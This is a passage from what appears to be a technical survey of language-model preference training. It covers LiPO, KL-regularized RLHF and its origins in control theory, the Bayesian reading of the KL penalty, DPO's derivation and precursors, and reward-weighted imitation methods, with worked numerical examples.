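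On the Reddit task, most methods improved when the team gave them more than two responses per prompt. These included DPO with every pair weighted equally, which doesn't use a list loss. Only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew.

The LiPO paper claims to be the first to connect language-model alignment explicitly to learning to rank. That is too strong, since Stiennon and colleagues had credited the field for their reward model's loss in 2020, and Zhu and colleagues had cited both ListNet and ListMLE in 2023. However, the LiPO team went much further by testing which learning-to-rank losses worked. They also knew the older work firsthand, because one member, Xuanhui Wang, had led the 2018 paper on LambdaLoss.

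*Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) has since applied the Plackett–Luce model to agents, which act over many steps, by ranking a batch of an agent's attempts. It uses ranks because the numerical rewards for long attempts are noisy and hard to compare across tasks. When the batch contains two attempts, the Plackett–Luce model leads to DPO's objective. The paper's algorithm stores past attempts, draws small batches from the store and trains the policy to imitate the best few in each. It performed as well as two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on a box-pushing puzzle and on answering questions with a search tool.

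### A search metric when the user sees one answer

LiPO-λ takes its weights from DCG, the search measure that NDCG normalizes. DCG discounts lower places on a results page because fewer people read them. LiPO-λ applies the discount to eight sampled responses, ranked by how much training has raised their probability relative to the reference model. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and users never see this ranking, so the original reason for the discount doesn't apply.

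NDCG depends on how a policy orders responses, so it can miss how often users get a poor one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a good, a fair or a poor response. One trained policy gives them 35%, 33% and 32% of the time, and another gives them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Both put the three in the right order, so both have a perfect NDCG, although users of the first policy get a poor response almost a third of the time. The average quality of each policy's responses would distinguish the two.

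LiPO-λ keeps pushing scores apart even after the ranking reaches a perfect NDCG, because it uses a pairwise logistic loss. NDCG, a measure from search, only determines how much weight each pair gets. There are two plausible reasons why this weighting helps.

The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the labels, so it treats a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ also takes account of the strength of preference. It gives the pair of best and worst responses about fifty times as much weight in the first list as in the second, if the two responses hold the same positions in both lists. This resembles the weighted pairwise loss that NVIDIA used in HelpSteer2-Preference. Weighting by strength of preference needs no assumption about a reader scanning down a page.

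The other is the discount, which, among eight responses, gives a pair in first and second place about 21 times as much weight as a pair in seventh and eighth with the same difference in labels. A policy should mostly produce good responses, so it makes sense to give more weight to telling the best from the nearly best than to sorting the poor ones. In LiPO's experiments, the full weights worked better on both datasets than weights without the discount or without the strength of preference. That supports the discount as a training heuristic, though a different discount might work better.

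When developers sample many responses and show the user only the one with the highest reward, the natural measure of the ranking is the quality of its top response. NDCG would also give partial credit for a good response in second place, which the user would never see.

These methods have also been applied back to search, where the measure has its original meaning. *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to rankers like those Amazon uses for product search, which have to balance relevance against other business goals. It fine-tunes an existing ranker on new goals, replacing DPO's log ratio with the change in each product's score, still multiplied by β. Its loss for ranked lists is ListNet's, applied to those changes.

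## The KL penalty and its origin in control theory

More than ten years before RLHF was applied to language models, control theorists formulated the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence for systems that act over many steps, and solved it exactly.

### A default behavior and a price for changing it

In a standard control problem, an agent has a list of actions and must find the best one for every situation. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, replaced the list with something more flexible. His system moves at random between states, and if nobody interferes it goes from state $x$ to state $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x)$. The controller may replace these probabilities with any others, $u(x'\mid x)$, at a cost per step of

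$$q(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ measures how undesirable the state is. Todorov compared the KL term to a payment for getting the system to depart from its usual behavior.

The controller cannot produce a transition that has zero probability without control, so a simulated robot cannot jump straight to its goal. Language models give every response some probability, however small, so for them the rule only puts a very large penalty on very unlikely responses.

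In 2005, Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* solved a related problem for continuous movement. In his example, a spider walking home should take the short route over a narrow bridge if it is sober, but go around the lake if it is drunk, because it might stagger into the water. Kappen's method penalizes steering less in directions where the system already moves a lot at random than in directions where it barely moves. A KL penalty on text has the same effect, since the penalty is smaller for promoting a fairly common response than for promoting a rare one.

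Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* that Kappen's problem is a special case of Todorov's, and called the whole class KL control problems. Kappen traced his key step, a logarithmic change of variable, to Erwin Schrödinger's early work on quantum mechanics, and Todorov cited related results that Wendell Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter published in 1982.

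### The best policy

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. (DPO starts from this rearrangement.) Substituting it into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

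$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a poor response 70% of the time, a fair one 20% and a good one 10%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.7, $0.2e\approx0.544$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.739$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.983, gives probabilities of 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373.

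| β | Poor | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

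Physicists know $\pi^*$ as the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature and the reward as minus the energy. The best achievable value, $\beta\log Z$, corresponds to a free energy. In large-deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, the same result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, published in the 1970s. The control theorists recognized the connection. Todorov noted that one of his solutions was a Gibbs distribution, and Kappen and colleagues called the minimization "well known".

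### Values for unfinished responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs to know how promising each unfinished response is. Control theory handles this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The equation is usually hard to solve because it contains a search for the best action. With a KL cost, that search has the closed-form answer above. If $v(x)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ onward, and $z(x)=e^{-v(x)}$, the equation becomes

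$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

This equation is linear in $z$, so ordinary methods for linear equations can solve it. Todorov used it to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times as fast as dynamic programming. On a simulated task of driving a car up a hill to a parking place, his method was about 10 times faster than one standard algorithm and 100 times faster than another.

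In RLHF the reward arrives only when the response is complete, and at that point $z=e^{r/\beta}$. Before that, $z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions sampled from the reference model.

Suppose the fair and good responses both begin with "He", and the poor one begins with "Boy". After "He", the reference model produces the fair response with probability 2/3 and the good one with probability 1/3. At β = 1, $z(\text{He})=\frac{2}{3}e+\frac{1}{3}e^2\approx4.28$ and $z(\text{Boy})=1$. The best policy multiplies the reference model's next-token probabilities by these values, which gives weights of $0.3\times4.28\approx1.28$ for "He" and 0.7 for "Boy". After normalizing, "He" rises from 30% to 65%. Repeating the step for what follows "He" gives the same final probabilities as before.

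Text fits this theory better than most physical systems do. Todorov's method assumes that the controller can produce any change that random noise can produce, which is false for a robot whose motors cannot reproduce the effect of a gust of wind. He called this a significant limitation. The assumption holds for a language model because its own choice of tokens is the only source of randomness in its response. However, GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, far too many to list in a system of equations.

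### Departing from what?

The KL penalty in RLHF measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. Two related techniques also use KL divergence but measure it from other distributions, which leads to different policies.

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because for $N$ possible responses the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log N$ minus the entropy. It preserves variety but not fluency, since almost all strings of tokens are gibberish and the uniform reference gives them the same probability as fluent text.

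Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, used a uniform reference policy to deal with noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 1, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0 or 2. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.5, so an agent that always relies on the lowest estimate will tend to underestimate the cost. Their method, G-learning, keeps the policy close to random at first and relaxes the penalty as the estimates improve. (Their β multiplies the cost instead of the penalty, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, the opposite of the RLHF convention.) They also noted that the reference could encode "softer prior knowledge", such as that walking into a wall is usually a bad idea.

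The third option is to measure how far the policy moves from its previous version. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) caps the KL divergence between the new policy's behavior and the data already collected. As in the closed-form solution, the update multiplies the old policy by an exponential, but it replaces the reward with an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. Trust-region methods also limit how much a policy can change in one update, and PPO restrains updates with a similar aim.

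The table applies each kind of penalty to the three responses above, at β = 1.

| KL divergence measured from | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Previous policy, after 1 update | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| Previous policy, after 2 updates | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 |
| Previous policy, after 10 updates | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

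After $k$ updates, penalizing departure from the previous policy gives the same result as using a fixed reference with β divided by $k$. The penalty keeps each step small but doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total. It also doesn't reliably preserve useful variety. When Peters and colleagues trained a simulated table-tennis robot to choose among strokes, a policy that started with a success rate of about 24% could settle too early at about 39%, while a better starting policy reached up to 59%.

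When RLHF uses PPO, the algorithm keeps each update small, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model throughout training.

### From melodies to language models

In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) developed a method that measures departure from the previous policy, and proved that its updates never raise the expected cost. Their work led to an algorithm called Ψ-learning. Jaques and colleagues brought KL control close to RLHF by giving Ψ-learning and G-learning a new reference, a neural network already trained on real melodies or molecules.

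Jaques and colleagues used the penalty to combine training data with rules of music theory without fully trusting either. A network trained only on data generated melodies that wandered, and the rules captured only part of what makes a melody pleasant. With the penalty, the network generated melodies that listeners rated as more pleasing than the original network's. The same method also raised the share of valid molecules when applied to molecule generation.

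They also tried a simpler method, which adds the logarithm of the reference probability to the reward. This looks like a KL penalty but lacks the term that rewards variety. In the example with three responses, the totals are −0.36 for the poor response, −0.61 for the fair one and −0.30 for the good one. The best policy under this method always gives the good response, although its total is only 0.06 higher than the poor response's. With the full KL penalty, the best policy gives the good response 37% of the time.

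Ziegler and colleagues kept the objective but replaced these algorithms with PPO. They wrote that the penalty preserves variety, keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and forms part of the task definition. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target distance and adjusted β during training. They raised β, by at most 2% per step, when the KL divergence was above the target, and lowered it when the divergence was below. The best policy has an exact form, and in a test with a known reward, they computed it and compared their trained policies with it.

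The control-theory name has since come back into use along with the formula. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, has a section titled "RLHF as KL-Regularized Control".

### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the closed-form solution as a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. RLHF training then searches for the closest approximation to that posterior that a language model can represent.

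Korbak and colleagues give a reason for the penalty that does not depend on flaws in the reward model. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a policy trained on reward alone would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Most people would not want a model that can write only one story, even if it is the best one. In their account, the penalty changes the goal from finding the single best response to finding a good distribution of responses.

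Their reading also separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach it in training. Developers can therefore choose a target without deciding how to approximate it. To stop a chatbot from cursing, for example, they could give every response with a curse a probability of zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged.

The Bayesian reading fits the Bradley–Terry model especially well at β = 1. In that model, $e^{r_i-r_j}$ is the odds that a labeler prefers response $i$ to response $j$, so at β = 1 the best policy's odds are the reference model's odds times the labelers' odds. In the example, the reference model is 7 times as likely to give the poor response as the good one, and labelers favor the good one by 7.4 to 1. The two nearly cancel, so the policy gives both responses about equally often. Setting β = 0.1 raises the labelers' odds to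 the tenth power, as if the same judgment counted ten times. Bayesian theory doesn't justify this, so even if a small β works well, it is hard to defend as a statement about evidence.

Korbak and colleagues noted that their account did not explain why, as Bai and colleagues had found, the average reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The closed-form solution predicts this in a simple case. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in reward at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

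Control theorists had already worked out most of the Bayesian reading. Rawlik and colleagues defined the probability of success at a task as an exponential of its negative cost, then treated control as inference about which actions led to success. Kappen and colleagues wrote that the control problem "is identical to" an inference problem. Korbak and colleagues placed their work in this tradition, which they called control as inference and credited to a 2018 paper by Sergey Levine. They applied it to language models and worked out its implications for collapse.

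### What stayed behind in control theory

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the objective without the earlier algorithms, and so left out the values of unfinished responses under the best policy. PPO usually trains a network to predict the remaining reward, but under the current policy. The function $z$ describes the best policy and can be estimated using only samples from the unchanged reference model. Todorov proposed an algorithm for this, Z-learning, which converged faster on a maze than Q-learning, a standard method.

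For language models, such estimates become unreliable at small β because a few rare, high-scoring responses account for nearly all of the average, and most samples miss them. Kappen had the same problem in 2005. Simple sampling was inefficient for steering a particle through narrow slits, so he used better-aimed samples.

Decoding-time methods, which change how a language model generates text without changing the model itself, also use these values. In Jaques and colleagues' adaptation of G-learning, the policy is the reference model's next-token probability times an exponential of a learned value. One can use this formula without retraining the language model. Korbak and colleagues described decoding-time methods as a way of sampling from the posterior, and their simplest example is to discard unacceptable responses and try again.

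Rejection sampling can draw exactly from the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty. It draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. At β = 1, this keeps every good response in the example, 37% of the fair ones and 14% of the poor ones, so about one draw in four is kept. With real responses, the highest reward is unknown and good responses may be rare, so each kept response can take many more draws.

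Combining solved problems is a less familiar part of the inheritance. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, showed in 2009 how to solve some new problems by mixing the solutions of old ones. In the language of RLHF, suppose a developer has the best policies $\pi_k^*$ for several rewards $r_k$, all with the same reference model and β, and wants the best policy for a reward $r$ that satisfies

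$$e^{r/\beta}=\sum_k w_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}.$$

No further training is necessary. It is enough to pick policy $k$ with probability proportional to $w_kZ_k$, where $Z_k$ is that policy's normalizing constant, and use it to generate the whole response.

This combined reward is high when any one of the separate rewards is high. Todorov's simulated arm, given two targets, reached for one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch if pushed off course. Developers usually want a response that is both helpful and harmless, which calls for adding the rewards, so Todorov's exact result covers the less useful case. For whole responses, the best policy for a sum of two rewards is proportional to $\pi_1^*\pi_2^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Applying that formula one token at a time is only an approximation, because it ignores how the rest of the response will turn out.

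Roboticists kept developing these methods. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces Kappen's approach through robot learning to a version that keeps replanning as the robot moves.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from samples. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response drawn from the policy, two common estimates are

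$$A=-\log\rho,\qquad B=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

$A$ and $B$ both have the right average. In the example, $A$ is −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32 for the three responses, and $B$ is 0.30, 0.04 and 0.58. Both average 0.34 under the example's policy. $B$ is attractive because it is never negative and usually varies less than $A$.

A good estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction, depending on where it enters the calculation. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted $\beta A$ from the reward, which the optimizer treats as a fixed number for each sample, so the average update follows the intended objective. If $A$ is instead added to the loss and the software differentiates it, the derivative for each sample is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$. This averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty exerts no average pull toward the reference model.

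With $B$ in the loss, the derivative is $(1-\rho)\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Its average is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. This holds the policy near the reference model but changes the best policy. In the example at β = 1, the probabilities become 0.319, 0.167 and 0.514. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its R1 reasoning model, adds $B$ to the loss token by token, so the closed-form solution only roughly describes GRPO's target policy.

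Some developers have dropped the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training models to reason, leaves it out on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to run a second model.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a program checks the answers. Unusual wording doesn't make a solution to an equation wrong, so there is less need to keep the policy near familiar text. Korbak and colleagues' argument about variety still applies, however. If two correct solutions earn the same reward, training on reward alone does nothing to preserve both. With the penalty, the best policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model does.

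### What the penalty cannot guarantee

A KL divergence that looks small can permit a large change in the policy. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 for continuations of 24 tokens. A policy with that divergence could write only text that the reference model would produce once in 2,981 attempts, since $e^8\approx2{,}981$. The divergence is also an average over prompts, so a value of 0.1 could mean a divergence of 10 on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest.

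The penalty offers limited protection against errors in the reward model. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 1.4 points of reward for a one-in-a-million response. If the reward model mistakenly scored that response 2 points above all others, the best policy would give it 99.8% of the time. A larger β would prevent this but would also limit real improvements.

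The KL penalty is also a poor measure of how much an answer's meaning has changed. Opening every answer with a harmless greeting that the reference model uses once in a thousand times adds 6.9 nats to the divergence. Inserting a "not" that the reference model would have included one time in ten adds only 2.3 nats, even though it may reverse the advice.

Staying close to the reference model also preserves its faults wherever the reward does not penalize them. If labelers cannot tell a true statement from a plausible false one, both get the same reward, and the best policy produces the two in the same ratio as the reference model did.

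The penalty also cannot correct what labelers reward. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Labelers even preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones. Raising β would only have moved the models back toward the summaries they wrote before training.

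## Direct preference optimization and earlier ways to fit a policy to rewards

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train a policy on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The derivation has four steps, three of which were published before 2023.

### The derivation

Direct preference optimization starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference model by an exponential of the reward and divides by a normalizing constant, $Z(x)$. Todorov gave an equivalent formula for control problems in 2006. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned it for language models in 2019. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) says they did so "without reference or derivation" and supplies a proof.

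The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model gave the fair response with probability 0.2 and the good one with probability 0.1. The best policy at β = 1 raised these to 0.274 and 0.373. The log ratios are $\log(0.274/0.2)=0.315$ and $\log(0.373/0.1)=1.316$. They differ by 1.00, which is the gap between the rewards of 1 and 2. Adding $\log Z$, or 0.684, to each log ratio recovers the rewards.

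The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels when the formula goes into it:

$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Finally, developers replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimize the negative log of this probability. The result is the pairwise logistic loss, with β times a log ratio as the score.

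Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, a predicted probability of 73% that the winner is preferred requires the winner's probability to rise about 22,000-fold relative to the loser's, which is only about 10% per token over a hundred-token summary.

### Recovering rewards from behavior

Solving for the reward means working out an agent's goals from how its behavior departs from a default. Control theorists call this inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, solved it for systems with a KL cost. In Todorov's notation, with default transition probabilities $p$ and $z=e^{-v}$, the best controller satisfies

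$$\log\frac{u^*(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)}=-v(x')-\log\sum_{x''}p(x''\mid x)\,z(x'').$$

If $x$ is a prompt and $x'$ a complete response, then $-v(x')$ is $r/\beta$ and the sum is $Z$, so this is DPO's formula for the reward in different notation.

The KL penalty makes the problem solvable. An agent without it always takes the best action, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much, and many cost functions fit the same behavior. With the penalty, the agent chooses each action with a probability that depends on how much better or worse it is than the others.

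Dvijotham and Todorov chose the values $v$ that made an expert's observed moves most probable, then calculated the costs from $v$. Earlier methods had to solve the control problem again for each candidate cost function. On grids with obstacles, the new method gave the same result as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2008), about 20 times faster. The expert in this test had no KL cost, which violated the method's assumptions. Even so, the recovered policy's cost was only 6% higher than the best policy's on a small grid and 0.3% higher on a large one.

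This method learns from demonstrations rather than comparisons. For a language model, it maximizes the same likelihood that developers already maximize when they train on example answers. A model trained that way therefore has an implied reward, equal to β times its log ratio to the reference model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), including DPO co-inventor Stefano Ermon, make the link to inverse reinforcement learning explicit in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They also trace the formula for the best policy to economists' models of choice, in which the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

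### Path consistency

Two papers from Google Brain came closer to DPO. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced path consistency learning for policies with an entropy bonus. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, then added a KL penalty toward a reference policy. For a single decision with only the KL penalty, their condition for the best policy is that

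$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=V^*(x)$$

for every response $y$. Since $V^*$ equals $\beta\log Z$, this is again DPO's formula for the reward, with one term moved across. In the example, the left side is 0.684 for all three responses. For an untrained policy it is 0, 1 and 2, which shows that the policy is not yet optimal.

Nachum and colleagues trained a policy together with an estimate of $V^*$ to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The condition holds for any action, whichever policy produced it, so they could train on stored data, as DPO does. Their reference was a lagging average of the policy being trained, whereas DPO's is fixed. In the earlier paper, they also used one network as both policy and value function, and wrote that "the actor itself can serve as its own critic". The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly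 a Reward Model*, expresses a similar idea.

The main difference is that path consistency learning requires a numerical reward for each action and uses the equation to find the policy. In DPO the reward is unknown, so the method expresses it in terms of the policy and fits the policy to human choices.

The DPO paper cites neither Dvijotham and Todorov nor Nachum and colleagues. It credits earlier work for the best-policy formula, and the equation for the reward follows from that formula in two lines of algebra. Independent derivation is therefore plausible, although the paper doesn't show whether its authors had seen the older versions.

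| Step in DPO | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Best policy for a known reward | Todorov, 2006 |
| Reward as a log ratio plus a constant | Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010; Nachum and colleagues, 2017 |
| Log ratios as Bradley–Terry scores, so that the constant cancels | New in DPO |
| Fitting scores to choices by maximum likelihood | Zermelo, 1929 |

### How original DPO was

DPO's new step relies on a fact statisticians had long known, that constants cancel in the Bradley–Terry model, but the step may not have been obvious. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper contained both a choice rule of this kind and the best-policy formula, yet four years passed before DPO combined them, even though many capable people had a strong incentive to simplify RLHF.

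Using comparisons also made $Z$ unnecessary, with no approximation. Dvijotham and Todorov could add up $Z$ because a state on their grid has only a few neighbors, and Nachum and colleagues trained an estimate of it. For text, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a reasonable direct estimate at β = 0.1 would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine anyway. These results make a good case for calling DPO original, even though most of its mathematics was old.

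Because of this cancellation, DPO's loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Lowering both scores by the same amount is harmless in a reward model, but DPO's scores come from probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose training cuts the winner's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.01. At β = 1, the predicted chance that the winner is preferred rises from 50% to 91%, so the loss falls, although the policy now gives the preferred response half as often. The remaining 0.24 of probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. A reinforcement learning loop would sample some of those responses and score them, rightly or wrongly, but DPO trains only on the compared responses.

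Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. In a test on movie reviews with a known reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimal policy, so PPO must have fallen well short of it.

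Researchers have since returned to squared losses like those of path consistency learning, which can use numerical rewards. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) minimizes the variance of the reward minus β times the log ratio across responses to the same prompt, which trains the policy to make this quantity equal for all of them. With two responses, this is a squared loss on the difference between their log ratios, which DPO also uses.

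Other methods keep $Z$ and calculate or approximate it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* replaces the reward with its quantile among the reference model's own responses. The new reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies a method that uses the average reward in place of $\beta\log Z$. In the three-response example, this gives 0.40 instead of 0.684 at β = 1, but the error shrinks to 0.02 at β = 10. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) trains a network to estimate $Z$ and shows that, for questions with checkable answers, the estimate also indicates how often the model gets each question right.

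### Imitating the best samples

Developers can also use the best-policy formula to avoid a reinforcement learning loop. They sample responses from the reference model, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and train the policy to imitate the weighted samples. With enough samples and a flexible enough policy, this gives $\pi^*$ exactly.

*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) analyzed an early method of this kind that Hinton had proposed in 1989. It showed when an update is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even if the update changes the policy's parameters a lot. For a policy that can represent any distribution, the guarantee holds because weighting each response's probability by its nonnegative reward changes the average reward from $\mathbb{E}[r]$ to $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, which is never lower.

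Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended Dayan and Hinton's framework to robot arms. An arm with several joints can move its hand in the desired direction in infinitely many ways, and they rewarded the ways that took little effort. Their method turned rewards into positive weights with an exponential and fitted the controller by weighted regression. It also adjusted the steepness of the exponential as it went, which made learning about four times faster in a small test. After some two hours of training, a simulated arm with three joints used almost exactly the optimal commands. A seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and came less close. (This is the 2007 article that the DPO paper credits for the best-policy formula.)

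Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method, from the late 1990s, uses a cruder weighting. As de Vries and colleagues describe it, the method draws a batch of samples, keeps the top fraction, refits the sampling distribution to them, and repeats. RAFT, which Hanze Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, does much the same with a language model, sampling several responses to each prompt and training the policy on the one with the highest reward.

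The table shows one update by each rule in the example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Rule for weighting samples | Poor | Fair | Good | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update (reference model) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| Weight by the reward | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| Weight by the reward plus 1 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.71 |
| Weight by $e^{r}$ | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 |
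| Keep the top 30% (cross-entropy method) | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.33 |
| Keep the best of 4 (RAFT) | 0.240 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 1.10 |

Adding 1 to every reward can change the result greatly if the rewards themselves are the weights. It doesn't affect exponential weights, because it multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalized. It also doesn't affect rules that use only the order of the rewards. Reward models have an arbitrary zero point, so exponential or rank-based weights suit them better than raw rewards.

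*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that language researchers were turning rewards into supervised training of this kind by 2018, before RLHF was applied to large language models. The older ideas also keep reappearing in new combinations. For example, de Vries and colleagues' method keeps the better of two randomly drawn attempts, which is the same rule as binary tournament selection in genetic algorithms.

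RAFT and the cross-entropy method learn from the samples they discard only that others were better. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) splits a reinforcement learning objective into two parts. The first is reward-weighted imitation, which pulls the policy toward samples with positive rewards and stops once the policy matches the weighted samples. The second, which RAFT and the cross-entropy method lack, pushes the policy away from samples with negative rewards. This push has no stopping point, because the policy can always make a bad response less likely.

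### The return of REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, in 1992. It samples a response $y$ and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

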